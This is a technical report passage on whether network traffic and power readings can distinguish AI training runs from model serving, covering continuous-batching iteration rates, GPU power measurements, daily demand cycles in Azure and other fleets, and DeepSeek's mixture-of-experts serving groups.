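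Newer networks also spread each flow over many paths. Slides from Meta (2025) describe a design that sends a flow's packets across the whole network and puts them back in order at the other end. A single link between switches would then carry a small part of each of many flows. Counters on the servers' ports avoid most of this mixing, since a training job normally doesn't share its GPUs with other jobs.

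### Where an observer would have to stand

The best place to see the rhythm is the network between servers, which is inside the building and under the operator's control. The links within a rack carry more data but are harder to reach. In all the experiments by Li, Liu and colleagues, more than 99 percent of the traffic came from GPUs sharing the work of single layers, and operators try to keep those GPUs in one server. The network between servers may therefore carry only a small share of the data, but its traffic follows the same steps.

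Researchers have reconstructed the timelines of training jobs from network flow records alone, without reading the data or accessing the customer's software. Serving a large mixture-of-experts model across many chips also produces synchronized exchanges, though at the faster pace of serving iterations, so synchronized bursts do not prove that a job is training.

The link to the outside world is usually separate from the training network. Meta's training clusters have a frontend network for loading data, saving checkpoints and logging, and a backend network for exchanges between GPUs. According to @Scale's *Networking 2026* (2026), Google has made a similar split, with its Jupiter network carrying traffic in and out of the data center and a new network, Virgo, connecting the AI chips.

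Training brings very little data into the cluster. A run that reads 15 trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each, takes in 60 terabytes. Over 54 days that averages 0.1 gigabits per second, a four-thousandth of the capacity of one GPU's 400-gigabit port. Checkpoints could add more outside traffic if an operator copied them to another site. SAKURAONE's designers planned for 256-GPU jobs that would each write several terabytes every hour to storage inside the cluster. Copying three terabytes an hour off site would put an average of 7 gigabits per second on the outside link, in an hourly rhythm unrelated to the training step.

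Outside traffic can be bursty for other reasons. The storage company Backblaze sees large volumes moving between its network and AI cloud providers. Help Net Security's *AI traffic is getting bigger, louder, and less predictable* (2026) describes this traffic as bursts concentrated on few endpoints, and Fierce Network's *AI 'elephant flows' challenge networks, Backblaze data shows* reports that it dropped sharply over the winter and rebounded in March. Bulk file transfers would explain both patterns. Neither article describes a repeating step, so a verifier could not treat such bursts as a sign of a run.

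The exception is a run that spans several buildings or sites. ZenML's *Scaling AI Network Infrastructure for Large Language Model Training*, a software company's summary of a Meta talk, describes the training of Llama 4. The run began on 32,000 GPUs and grew to about 100,000, some of them three kilometers apart. Meta's job scheduler places GPUs to reduce traffic between distant parts of the network, but it cannot eliminate that traffic for a synchronous job.

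Suppose two sites train a 400-billion-parameter model together, and each adds up its own gradients before sending the result to the other. At two bytes per parameter, 800 gigabytes cross the link in each direction at every step. If a step takes ten seconds, including two for the exchange, the link would carry 3.2 terabits per second in each direction for two seconds and then be idle for eight. Encryption would hide the contents but not this timing. If the sites computed while they exchanged data, the same volume could be spread over the whole step at a steady 640 gigabits per second. The rhythm would then be faint, but the link would still carry about 6,000 times as much data as the run's training text requires.

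## One serving engine with continuous batching

How much of a rhythm one serving engine keeps depends on its traffic and on the way it schedules each iteration.

### The scheduler loop

Early engines served requests in fixed batches. All the requests in a batch started together, and the engine took no new ones until the longest answer was complete, so new users waited. In 2022, Yu and colleagues replaced this arrangement in a system called Orca, whose scheduler chooses the batch afresh before every iteration. Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, credit that work with introducing continuous batching. In a modern engine such as vLLM, which is open source, one turn of the loop has five steps:

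1. The scheduler admits waiting requests to the batch, up to a limit on the number of requests and on the tokens it may process in one iteration.
2. It allocates memory for each request's key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for every token the request has processed so far. Without this cache, the engine would have to reread the whole text to produce each new token.
3. The GPU makes one pass through the model. Each request that is already decoding contributes one token, and a new request contributes some or all of its prompt.
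4. The engine picks the next token for each decoding request and sends it to the user.
5. Requests that have produced an end marker or reached their length limit leave the batch, and the engine frees their memory for the next turn.

The cache grows with every token, so memory often limits the size of the batch. Storing the cache in small blocks, as vLLM does, lets more requests share a GPU, according to *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026). When memory runs short, new requests wait in a queue. In *Dissecting the Carbon–SLO Tension in Geo-Distributed LLM Serving*, Topcu, Cim and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier models of serving for leaving out this wait. The numbers of requests and tokens and the mix of text lengths can all change from one iteration to the next (*CoRun*, 2026).

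### How long an iteration takes

The length of an iteration depends mainly on how many requests are decoding and how many prompt tokens the engine reads in the same pass. A simple formula adds three costs:

T = t₀ + aB + pC

Here t₀ is the fixed time that every pass needs, B is the number of decoding requests, a is the extra time for each of them, C is the number of prompt tokens in the pass, and p is the time per prompt token. The fixed time covers loading the model's weights from memory, launching the computation, and some work on the server's CPU. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* (2026) treats this CPU time as a constant for each type of GPU.

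The prompt term fits measurements well except for very short prompts. *Threshold-Based Exclusive Batching for LLM Inference* (2026) reports that prefill time in seven models increased almost perfectly linearly with the number of tokens per iteration, up to about 8,000. Topcu and colleagues found that prefill time stays nearly flat up to a few hundred tokens, because so few tokens do not fully use the GPU.

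The decode term is a rougher approximation. Topcu and colleagues measured decode times that first grew more slowly than the batch, then rose sharply once the GPU was saturated. Ramani and Tantawi still predicted the average time between tokens on an H100 to within about 5 percent for one model and 8 percent for another by assuming that iteration time grows in proportion to the number of active requests.

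Their model also explains why a is not quite constant. Producing the k-th answer token for a request with an n-token prompt takes β + γ(n + k), where β is the time to compute one token and γ is the time to read or write one token's entry in the cache. With a 1,000-token prompt, the cache time is about 50 percent higher for the 500th answer token than for the first. Iterations therefore lengthen slightly as answers grow, even when the batch contains the same requests.

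The numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose that the fixed cost is 15 milliseconds, each decoding request adds 0.2 milliseconds, and the engine reads prompts at 20,000 tokens per second, or 0.05 milliseconds per token:

| Decoding requests | Prompt tokens in the pass | Iteration time | Cadence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 17 ms | 59 Hz |
| 50 | 0 | 25 ms | 40 Hz |
| 100 | 0 | 35 ms | 29 Hz |
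| 50 | 250 | 37.5 ms | 27 Hz |
| 50 | 1,000 | 75 ms | 13 Hz |

One more decoding request barely changes the iteration time, but a single 1,000-token prompt triples it, delaying the next word for all 50 waiting users. According to *Large-Scale LLM Inference with Heterogeneous Workloads* (Lin, Han and colleagues, 2026), practical systems process at most one prompt at a time on each GPU, because a second would nearly double the iteration time with no gain from parallelism.

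### How arrivals move the period

Suppose the same engine receives ten requests every three seconds, each with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. In three seconds it runs ten long iterations, which take 0.75 seconds in total, and 90 short ones, which take the other 2.25 seconds. The average iteration lasts 30 milliseconds, so an answer takes 15 seconds and about 50 requests are decoding at any time, as the example assumed.

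If requests arrive at random, the long iterations fall at random moments. Real prompts also differ in length, so each one delays the next iteration by a different amount, and the 25-millisecond beat restarts at an unpredictable point about three times a second. With independent arrivals, the number of decoding requests also varies around its average, typically by √50, or about 7, which shifts the decode-only iteration rate by about 2 Hz either way.

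The spectrum of such an engine would have a hump several hertz wide near 40 Hz, far broader than a training line. Kimpson and colleagues assume that decode has no characteristic frequency. This is slightly too strong for a single engine, but the simplification makes little difference because the hump is so broad and so far above the usual training cadences.

Iteration times also depend on the kind of traffic. Lin and colleagues give averages of more than 1,000 prompt tokens for summarization, and fewer than 100 prompt tokens but over 900 answer tokens for creative writing. Under the formula, a summarization prompt adds 50 milliseconds or more to an iteration, and a creative-writing prompt adds less than 5. Iteration times would therefore vary less on an engine that mostly writes stories than on one that mostly summarizes documents.

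Real arrivals are also less even than the random ones in this example. Ramani and Tantawi cite a 213-day record of an Azure service that runs OpenAI's models, in which the burstiness of requests changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. An engine may therefore have a fairly clear cadence for several minutes and then lose it.

### Making the beat steadier

Engines can make iteration times more even by splitting long prompts, a method called chunked prefill that the Sarathi-Serve system introduced. If the example engine splits each 1,000-token prompt into four chunks of 250, no iteration lasts longer than 37.5 milliseconds. In three seconds, it runs 40 iterations of that length and 60 of 25 milliseconds. The average is still 30 milliseconds, but the standard deviation falls from 15 milliseconds to about 6.

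Smaller chunks add work because each chunk has to read the cache entries of the earlier ones. In Ramani and Tantawi's model, the cache work for a prompt of n tokens in c chunks is γn(c + 1)/2, so four chunks need 2.5 times as much cache work as a single pass. Cache work is only one part of the total prefill work. Operators choose a chunk size that balances a quick first word for new users against steady output for everyone else.

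If prompts arrive fast enough to fill every iteration to its token limit, each pass does nearly the same amount of work and the variation almost disappears. So a busy engine with chunked prefill can be more regular than a half-empty one.

A more thorough remedy is to run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, called pools. *Analytical Modeling and Optimal GPU Provisioning for Disaggregated LLM Inference* gives each pool its own iteration time, which depends on the number and length of the prompts in the prefill pool, and on the batch size and the amount of cached text in the decode pool. New prompts no longer interrupt the decode engines, so their iteration time changes only as requests join, grow and leave. It would be steadiest in an engine that is always at its maximum batch size, where a waiting request immediately fills each free place.

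### Power on the GPU and the server

The two phases of serving are easiest to see in a GPU's power draw when it handles one batch at a time. In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues (2024) ran the same request three times in a row on each of five models. In every run, power spiked while the engine read the prompt, often above the GPUs' rated power, then stayed lower and steadier for a longer stretch while the engine wrote the answer. Longer prompts raised the spike, while longer answers extended the steady stretch without changing its power level.

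The contrast shrinks in a busy engine. Topcu and colleagues measured about 95 percent of rated power during decode with large batches on 400-watt NVIDIA A100 GPUs, so the range of 40 to 60 percent that Wilkins and colleagues give for decode does not hold for large batches.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PowerTrace*, found the same saturation on newer chips. With up to 256 requests in progress, mean power reached about 400 watts on the A100 and up to 690 watts on the H100 and H200, both rated at 700 watts. A GPU this close to its limit can draw little more power when a prompt arrives. In 12 of the 18 combinations of GPU and model they tested, power changed fastest at intermediate loads of 8 to 64 requests.

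The largest swings come from gaps in the traffic. With a model loaded but no requests, an A100 draws about 73 watts and an H200 about 121. Wang and colleagues replayed recorded traffic on two H200s that shared one 32-billion-parameter model. During a steady stretch, both GPUs stayed near their power limits. During a sparse and bursty stretch, their combined power jumped repeatedly between about 280 watts and 1.1 kilowatts. The 99th percentile of the change in power per second rose from 35 watts in the steady stretch to 738 in the bursty one.

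The power draw of the GPUs within a replica rises and falls almost in step. Across 19 tests with two or four GPUs, the fastest changes in the server's power were typically 93 percent as large as the sum of the individual GPUs' fastest changes. With very large models, many more chips change power together.

Power draw also varies widely when measured across whole servers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Llama 3 70B served on a machine with four H100s and two CPUs. The idle server drew about 420 watts. Under load, its GPUs and CPUs levelled off at 2.8 to 2.9 kilowatts, against a combined rating of 3.52. During three minutes at a steady 25 requests per second, average power stayed near 2.8 kilowatts, but there were still sudden drops.

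GPUs account for most of the swing in power, though other parts also draw a good deal. Patel and colleagues attribute about 60 percent of a server's power to its GPUs on average, and *TokenPowerBench* (2025) puts the GPU share of energy use at over 60 percent.

Power also oscillates much faster inside the chip. Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops*, recorded abrupt changes of 50 to 150 watts on one A100 while it answered prompts, with readings about every 25 milliseconds. They then simulated single operations and found power oscillating at about 4 million and 29 million cycles per second, probably because of nested loops in the arithmetic and the scheduling of instructions. These oscillations can make the chip's voltage dip and cause errors. They are at least about 100,000 times faster than a serving iteration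 and don't help identify the kind of work from a facility meter.

None of these measurements is fast enough to follow a 40 Hz iteration, which needs more than 80 readings a second. *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), the public release of the Llama server traces, has five or ten readings a second. The fastest example from Wang and colleagues has about 50. It is therefore still uncertain how far a GPU's power falls between decode passes.

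### What a half-second average keeps

A meter that averages over half a second removes nearly all of the iteration rhythm, however deep those dips are. The formula for a meter's averaging window gives the share of each swing that survives:

| What repeats | Frequency | Share of the swing left |
|---|---|---|
| Decode-only iteration | about 40 Hz | at most 2% |
| Iteration with a 1,000-token prompt | 13 Hz | 4% |
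| Training step of one second | 1 Hz | 64% |
| Training step of two seconds | 0.5 Hz | 90% |
| A full batch of requests, replaced every five seconds | 0.2 Hz | 98% |

Half-second power readings still include the extra energy of each prompt. Suppose again, for illustration, that the example GPU draws 400 watts during decode and 650 watts during a 75-millisecond iteration with a prompt. One such iteration raises a half-second reading by 250 × 0.075/0.5, or 37.5 watts. The engine receives 1.67 prompts per half-second on average, but the number varies at random, so the readings scatter by roughly 50 watts around a mean of 462. The meter therefore shows irregular noise that depends on how many prompts arrived, rather than separate spikes.

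Slower changes remain almost unchanged. They include the rise and fall in the number of active requests over the roughly 15 seconds an answer takes, the drops to idle when traffic pauses, and the daily cycle. If users arrive independently, the first two have no fixed period, so they spread over a range of frequencies that overlaps with training cadences.

A meter that doesn't average is exposed to aliasing instead. Kimpson and colleagues assume such a meter in their standard case, taking 20 readings a second. It would show a 39.5 Hz cycle as a false 0.5 Hz cycle, since 39.5 Hz is half a hertz below twice the sampling rate. The hump around 40 Hz would fold onto the lowest few hertz, where training lines lie. It would be too broad to look like a line, but it would add noise. Averaging over half a second before each reading would remove most of that noise, but would also weaken a 1 Hz training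 line by about a third.

### When serving is slow and regular

Continuous batching usually breaks up any slow rhythm, but Wang and colleagues produced one under controlled conditions. They kept 32 requests in progress at all times and made every answer exactly 512 tokens long. The requests started together and finished together, and new ones replaced them together. Each replacement changed the power, so the trace repeated at what they call the batch-turnover period. For their 32- and 14-billion-parameter models, this period matches the range of training steps:

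| GPU and model size | GPUs per replica | Turnover period | Turnover cadence | Implied iteration cadence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 32 billion | 1 | 26.4 s | 0.04 Hz | 19 Hz |
| A100, 32 billion | 4 | 9.7 s | 0.10 Hz | 53 Hz |
| H200, 32 billion | 1 | 11.1 s | 0.09 Hz | 46 Hz |
| H200, 32 billion | 4 | 4.2 s | 0.24 Hz | 122 Hz |
| H200, 14 billion | 4 | 2.5 s | 0.40 Hz | 205 Hz |

The last column divides the 512 tokens by the turnover period. Small models on several fast GPUs can run well above the 20 to 50 Hz of a typical chat service.

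These slow swings are much weaker than those of training. Four A100s serving the 14-billion-parameter model drew a steady 1.15 kilowatts, with spikes of about 400 watts (100 watts per GPU) every 5.3 seconds. The same model on four H100s or H200s produced only small ripples in power draw. In the published training trace, each H100's power draw falls by about 600 watts.

The rhythm also depends on answers having equal lengths. If the time to write an answer varies by 20 percent, the requests drift apart a little more with each replacement. After six rounds, their typical spread would be √6 × 20 percent, or about half the period, and the turnover would hardly show. Answer lengths in ordinary conversations vary far more, so a public chat service should not produce this pattern. Offline jobs that write a fixed-length label or summary for each of many documents could keep it much longer.

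An operator can also submit offline work in separate batches. In tests by Vercellino and colleagues, a server that received all its prompts at once reached high power almost immediately and finished in about 10 to 85 seconds, depending on the number of prompts and the length limit. If a server ran a series of equal 30-second batches and fell idle briefly between them, its power would have a spectral line near 0.03 Hz. Vercellino and colleagues did not test this, but the old fixed-batch engines worked in much the same way.

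A heavily loaded prefill pool can be regular for a different reason: if the queue is never empty and every iteration reads a full quota of prompt tokens, all iterations take about the same time. At 20,000 tokens per second, a quota of 8,192 tokens takes about 0.42 seconds per iteration, or 2.4 Hz, and a quota of 16,384 gives 1.2 Hz. Reading a 131,072-token prompt in a single pass would take more than six seconds. *Threshold-Based Exclusive Batching for LLM Inference* describes quotas of up to about 8,000 tokens as typical, so iterations in most pools should be shorter than the usual training step.

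Such a pool has a regular period, but its power varies little because the GPUs are almost always busy. When Wang and colleagues sent 2,048-token prompts to single H200s, 95 percent of the power readings were above 681 watts, close to the 700-watt limit. Their sensor smooths its readings over about a second, so it could have missed brief dips between iterations. A faster power meter on a loaded prefill server would show how deep any such dips are. On a facility meter, the dips of separate replicas would mostly cancel.

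## A cloud serving fleet over a day

User demand rises and falls over the day for all replicas of a service at once, so this daily cycle shows up on a facility meter, while the replicas' separate swings mostly cancel out. If serving always had this cycle and training never did, a verifier could tell them apart with an ordinary utility meter that records power every 15 minutes. Microsoft's Azure cloud is a good test of this idea because the company's researchers have published both request records and power figures.

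### How requests arrive

Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DynamoLLM*, followed two Azure services for a week, one for coding and one for conversation. Both were busiest in working hours and quietest at night and on weekends. At its peak, the conversation service processed 1.7 times as many tokens per second as on average, and 3.3 times as many as at its quietest. The coding service varied far more, with a peak 2.8 times its average and 34.6 times its minimum. Vercellino and colleagues report that the public Azure data cover nine days and more than 44 million requests, or about 57 per second. The records include only a subset of the traffic, so they are more useful for showing how load changes over time than for estimating its total volume.

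The daily curve is smooth when requests are counted over long windows. *AI Greenferencing* (2025) counts both services' requests in 15-minute windows and finds a correlation above 0.994 between one window and the next. Over seconds and minutes, the same traffic is uneven. *DualScale* (2026) compares request rates in an Azure record across windows of 0.1 to 10,000 seconds. If requests arrived independently at a steady rate, the variance of the request rate would fall to a tenth when the windows were ten times as long. In the Azure record, the normalized variance is only slightly larger for short windows than for windows of 1,000 seconds or more, where it levels off at about 0.7. Busy minutes therefore tend to fall within busy hours, and averaging over a few minutes does not produce a steady load.

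Newer records are much larger. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) samples a week of traffic in June 2026 from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) releases a year of requests to a platform that hosts thousands of mostly open models. *FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers four months on a global marketplace with roughly 10,000 GPUs.

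| Record | Length | Requests | Average per second | Daily cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure public data | 9 days | 44 million | 57 | Strong, deepest for coding |
| GitHub Copilot sample (Liu and colleagues) | 1 week | 761 million | about 1,260 | Peaks 4 to 5 times the baseline |
| Model-hosting platform (Nixon and colleagues) | 1 year | 6.12 billion | about 190 | Busiest on weekday afternoons and evenings, UTC |
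| Global marketplace (Zhang and colleagues) | 4 months | 1.48 billion | about 140 | Not pronounced |

Over the year-long record, daily requests rose through mid-2025, peaked in late summer and fall, and then declined, while the median answer shrank from a few hundred tokens to under 100. The daily and weekly cycles persisted throughout. Most of the models had uneven traffic, and for many of them busy periods clustered together.

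On the global marketplace, the busiest 5 percent of seconds carried at least 9.5 percent of an hour's requests, and up to 18 percent for small models. If traffic were spread evenly, they would carry 5 percent. Second-to-second jumps in traffic were smallest around midday and largest late at night. Users' working hours thus affected the size of the jumps, even though the number of requests hardly followed those hours.

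### Azure's training and serving clusters

In 2024, Patel and colleagues published a rare comparison of production training and serving clusters at one large cloud provider. Their instruments read the power of whole rows of racks every two seconds. The figures date from a time when the A100 was a standard GPU:

| Share of the cluster's provisioned power | Training | Serving |
|---|---|---|
| Peak use | 97% | 79% |
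| Spare power at the peak | about 3% | about 21% |
| Largest jump within 2 seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Largest jump within 40 seconds | not given | 11.8% |

The training cluster's peaks nearly used up its provisioned power, the amount the building reserves for the cluster, because all the GPUs reached high power together. On the serving cluster, requests reached different replicas at different times, so their prefill spikes rarely lined up. The largest jump on the serving cluster was 9 percent within two seconds and only 11.8 percent within 40 seconds, which suggests that most of the short-term movement was quick jitter, not a steady climb.

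The 3 percent figure is uncertain because *POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, put spare power in training clusters at about 10 percent. The serving figure barely changed between the two versions. Readings taken every two seconds cannot show how often steps shorter than four seconds repeat, so the comparison gives the size of the training swings but not their frequency.

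Public work since then has relied more on modeled power than on measured power. Alibaba released one of the largest recent datasets, with hourly records of job type and GPU use for 155,410 GPUs over 185 days, but no power readings. In *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, Li (2026) estimated the power from typical curves for each kind of work and got an average of 55.8 megawatts, with a plausible range of about 46 to 69. The fleet mixed training, live serving, offline serving and development work, so it doesn't allow a clean comparison like Azure's.

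*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), an October review, still likens training to a steady industrial load at hourly resolution. Training power therefore varies more than serving power over seconds but less over a day, and a 15-minute meter could distinguish the two only by the daily difference.

### From requests to a 24-hour power profile

Wilkins and colleagues built a site's daily power curve from a request stream in four stages:

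1. They ran seven models on real A100 and H100 servers at request rates from 0.125 to 4 per second, and recorded GPU power. For each combination of model and hardware, they sorted the readings into 8 to 12 typical power levels.
2. They trained a small neural network to predict the power level from two numbers, the count of active requests and the latest change in that count.
3. For a new request stream, they estimated from the prompt and answer lengths when each request would start and finish. Each server handles up to 64 requests at once, and the rest queue. This gives the count of active requests at every moment.
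4. They drew power readings from the predicted levels, added 1 kilowatt per server for other equipment, summed the servers, and multiplied by 1.3 to account for cooling and electrical losses.

For most conventional models, the simulated energy use was within 5 percent of the measured value. The error was about 11 percent for two mixture-of-experts models, because their power draw depends on which experts process the text.

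The simulated site had 240 servers, each with eight A100s running a 70-billion-parameter model. The input was Azure coding traffic for May 16, 2024. Power averaged 0.63 megawatts and peaked at 0.75 in the afternoon, a peak-to-average ratio of 1.19. That is far below the ratio of 2.8 that Stojkovic and colleagues found for the coding service's tokens over a week.

Idle power explains much of this gap. An idle A100 draws 73 watts, and an idle server with eight of them draws about 1.6 kilowatts, including the other equipment. With cooling and losses, 240 idle servers draw 0.49 megawatts, or about two-thirds of the peak. Requests could therefore change the site's power by only about a quarter of a megawatt.

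Wilkins and colleagues gave every server its own copy of the Azure stream, shifted by a random amount of time. The daily cycle survived, so the shifts must have been short compared with a day, but they separated the shorter bursts. If the shifts spread a one-minute burst over an hour, about four of the 240 servers would be in the burst at any moment. In a real fleet, a load balancer divides incoming requests among the servers, so a burst could reach all 240 at once and make the site's power jump. The researchers acknowledge that arrivals in production are more correlated and would smooth out less.

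Data from Alibaba's fleet provide some evidence on this point, but they cover whole clusters over hours, not individual servers over seconds. Li found that the fleet's power fluctuated 1.76 times as much as it would have if its clusters had varied independently. Shared daily and weekly patterns accounted for about 15 percent of the excess variance, and changes in capacity accounted for another 20 percent. The cause of the rest is unknown.

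### A simulated serving site beside a training site

Vercellino and colleagues simulated a full year at a 1-megawatt serving site with 284 servers, each holding four H100s. They took the hourly and weekday pattern of requests from the Azure data. In each one-minute step, the simulation activated just enough servers to answer requests within about ten seconds and left the others idle. It spread requests evenly within each minute, so its profiles contain no bursts shorter than a minute.

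They also simulated a 10-megawatt site that ran a mix of training and fine-tuning jobs, with submission times based on the job records of a Shanghai AI laboratory. Each site ran at four levels of average utilization, meaning the share of servers in use. The ratio of peak to average power over the year was almost the same for both sites, except at the lowest level:

| Average utilization | Training site | Serving site |
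|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

At the serving site, load rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. The training site also had a daily cycle, because it ran 2,500 to 10,000 small jobs a day and staff submitted them around their working hours, with more after 8 a.m. and peaks after 4 p.m. A single run that occupied the whole site for weeks would not have this daily cycle.

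Both cycles faded at 80 percent utilization because nearly every server was busy for much of the day. At that utilization, queues at the training site averaged more than six hours, which researchers may tolerate, and the serving site left about 15 percent of requests unanswered. Operators of live services would probably avoid running that close to the limit, so saturation alone is unlikely to explain a flat daily load at a site that serves only live users.

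Planning studies assume flatter profiles for both training and serving. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) uses a tool from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to generate one typical day for each, with average power at 98.7 percent of the peak for training and 92.3 percent for serving. According to *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers* (2026), the tool's user chooses the daily pattern, from nearly flat to one that follows business hours. A verifier therefore can't use the 6-point gap to learn how real sites differ.

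### What flattens the day

Daily demand cycles can partly or fully cancel when users are in different time zones. If two regions have equal demand that follows a daily sine wave, and one is h hours ahead, the swing in their combined demand, relative to its average, is cos(πh/24) times that of each region. A three-hour offset, the difference between the US coasts, leaves 92 percent of the swing, an eight-hour offset leaves half, and a twelve-hour offset leaves none. Consistent with this, the Copilot sample, which came only from US regions, had a strong daily cycle, while the global marketplace had almost none.

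A single site gets the benefit only if the provider sends it requests from far away. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) points out that providers may route requests between regions according to capacity and price. Such routing can weaken the cycle at a site but may not remove it.

So far, AI agents run mostly during the hours when their users are active, although they carry out tasks in many steps without waiting for a person and could in principle work all night. Agents started 87 percent of the calls in the Copilot sample, yet its daytime peaks were still four to five times the baseline. An agent usually finishes soon after someone gives it a task. In the coding sessions that *TraceLab* (2026) covers, the median response took about 38 seconds and the mean about four minutes, and 1 percent took longer than about 44 minutes. Agents would even out the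 daily load much more if people routinely left them tasks that last until morning.

Providers also sell batch processing at a discount to customers who can wait hours for an answer, which lets them fill quiet periods. It is less clear how much of this work moves to the night. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that requests to hosted open models are lowest around 6 to 8 a.m. and highest around 3 to 4 p.m. It suggests that batch and automated calls add to the weekday peaks, which would make the cycle deeper. At Alibaba, Li found that high-priority training and offline serving jobs that had waited at least an hour to start used 0.008 megawatts on average, less than a thousandth of the power used by all jobs of those types. Deliberate delay therefore did little to flatten that fleet's load.

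The fleet's power varied by 3.4 megawatts over a typical day, or 6 percent of the average. The scheduler appears to have reduced the variation by giving idle GPUs to other work. Within each cluster, the combined power of the different kinds of work varied 0.65 times as much as it would have if they had been independent, so one kind tended to fall as another rose.

Starting a new eight-GPU server takes six to eight minutes, including about three to download the model, according to Stojkovic and colleagues. Operators therefore usually keep enough servers running for the peak load. For a service like Azure's coding assistant, whose peak is 2.8 times its average, this leaves about 64 percent of the capacity unused over a week. Operators thus have a strong reason to give the spare GPUs other jobs, including training, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek does at night.

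### User traffic on the outside link

A live service also exchanges data with its users, so traffic on its outside link should follow the same daily curve, but the volume of text is small. The Copilot sample contains 95 trillion tokens by one of the paper's counts and about 45 trillion by another. At four bytes per token, that averages 2.4 to 5 gigabits per second over the week. The year of requests that Nixon and colleagues released averages only 0.04 gigabits per second. Services stream answers in small pieces, each with its own formatting, but even if this made every answer token 50 times larger, the average for that year would be under 0.2 gigabits per second.

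The training run in the earlier example needed about 0.1 gigabits per second for its text, so the amount of traffic does not distinguish training from serving. The timing of traffic could be more useful. If user traffic falls at night to a quarter of its daytime level while the site's power stays level, the GPUs are probably doing something other than answering users. They could be training a model, or they could equally be running a large batch job whose input arrived hours earlier.

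Even for live requests, network traffic only loosely indicates how much computing the servers do. In the Copilot sample, servers could reuse earlier results for about 90 percent of the prompt tokens within a session, so most of the text crossing the link needed little new computation. Images and video would weaken the relationship further because they take up far more bytes than text.

### Flat and varying days as evidence

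A flat daily power curve is weak evidence of training because very different mixes of work can produce the same daily swing. Suppose training power is constant and serving power swings by 40 percent of its average over a day, roughly as in the simulated site with 240 servers. A site that uses 85 percent of its power for training and 15 percent for serving would then have a daily swing of 6 percent. Alibaba's fleet also had a 6 percent swing, although Li's breakdown implies that training used at most about 54 percent of the power that went to jobs.

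Power that varies over the day does not rule out training either, since a training run can add load at all hours while user demand rises and falls. At the average power of the earlier H100 example, a run on 10,000 GPUs would add about 6.4 megawatts to Alibaba's load. The daily swing would still be 3.4 megawatts, but its share of the total would fall from 6.1 to 5.5 percent. A verifier might notice the increase in power when the run began. However, the fleet's power also grew by 39 percent over the six months as Alibaba added capacity in steps, and a new run could look like one of those steps.

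Power draw in the quietest hour of the night is more informative than the size of the daily swing, because it limits how large a continuous training run could be. A verifier who knows how many chips a site has and what they draw when idle can calculate the site's minimum power, such as the 0.49 megawatts for the 240 servers. An A100 server going from idle to full load adds about 3.4 kilowatts, including cooling and losses, so if that site fell to 0.54 megawatts every night, at most about 15 servers could have been training at full power around the clock. An operator could avoid this limit by pausing the run every night, but the run would take longer. Where power stays high all night, the limit is too loose to be useful, and the verifier would need faster readings to look for the training step itself.

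## DeepSeek's serving system

*DeepSeek-V3/R1 Inference System Overview*, published in early 2025, describes how DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models. Up to 144 GPUs ran each serving iteration together, many more than in the small replicas whose power researchers have measured. At night, the company moved some of its servers to research and training, so the load pattern on those machines could change from serving to training.

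### Why a whole group shares each iteration

V3 and R1 are mixture-of-experts models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Each expert layer has 256 experts and sends each token to eight of them, plus one that all tokens use. DeepSeek spreads the experts over a group of GPUs, so a GPU in a decode group holds only two of a layer's experts, counting spare copies.

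Each GPU keeps its own users' requests and does part of every layer alone. At an expert layer, it sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts, and those GPUs send back the results. These two all-to-all exchanges occur in 58 of V3's 61 layers, so one iteration contains 116 exchanges. A GPU can't start the next layer until it has its results, so the whole group finishes the iteration at nearly the same time.

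This works only if every GPU takes part. Even if only one request is left in the group, its next token may need experts on any of the other GPUs, so they all have to run the iteration too. vLLM's documentation page *Data Parallel Deployment* describes how the engine handles this. While any worker (usually one GPU) has a request in progress, the workers without requests run empty "dummy" passes. Every few iterations, the workers check whether all of them are idle, and they can pause only if they are.

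Other engines follow the same rule. In SGLang, another open-source engine, a code change by the developer ispobock (2024) added an idle mode for workers that have nothing to process but must still synchronize. SGLang's current documentation lists prefill, decode and idle as the possible worker modes. AMD's ATOM engine gives idle workers a dummy batch whenever any worker has unfinished work (*ATOM Distributed Inference Guide*). Workers that don't share experts run independently and need no empty passes, according to documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

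A nearly empty group therefore keeps iterating in sync. Its iterations should get shorter because each one involves less work, while its power falls.

One long prompt can also delay other requests. AMD's *DP Attention and TBO for DeepSeek-V4 on MI355X* describes eight GPUs, one of which starts processing 1,024 prompt tokens while the other seven decode 16 tokens each. The seven must either pad their data to 1,024 tokens or stop decoding and run a dummy prefill. DeepSeek avoids this problem by using separate groups of GPUs for prefill and decode.

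### Group size and cadence

DeepSeek's prefill groups each have 32 GPUs in four servers, and its decode groups each have 144 GPUs in 18 servers. Users received an average of 20 to 22 tokens per second, which would mean about 21 iterations per second if each iteration produced one token per user. V3 can also guess a second token in each pass and check it in the next, which Zhao and colleagues report makes output 1.8 times faster. If the service used this method throughout, its decode groups ran at about 12 iterations per second.

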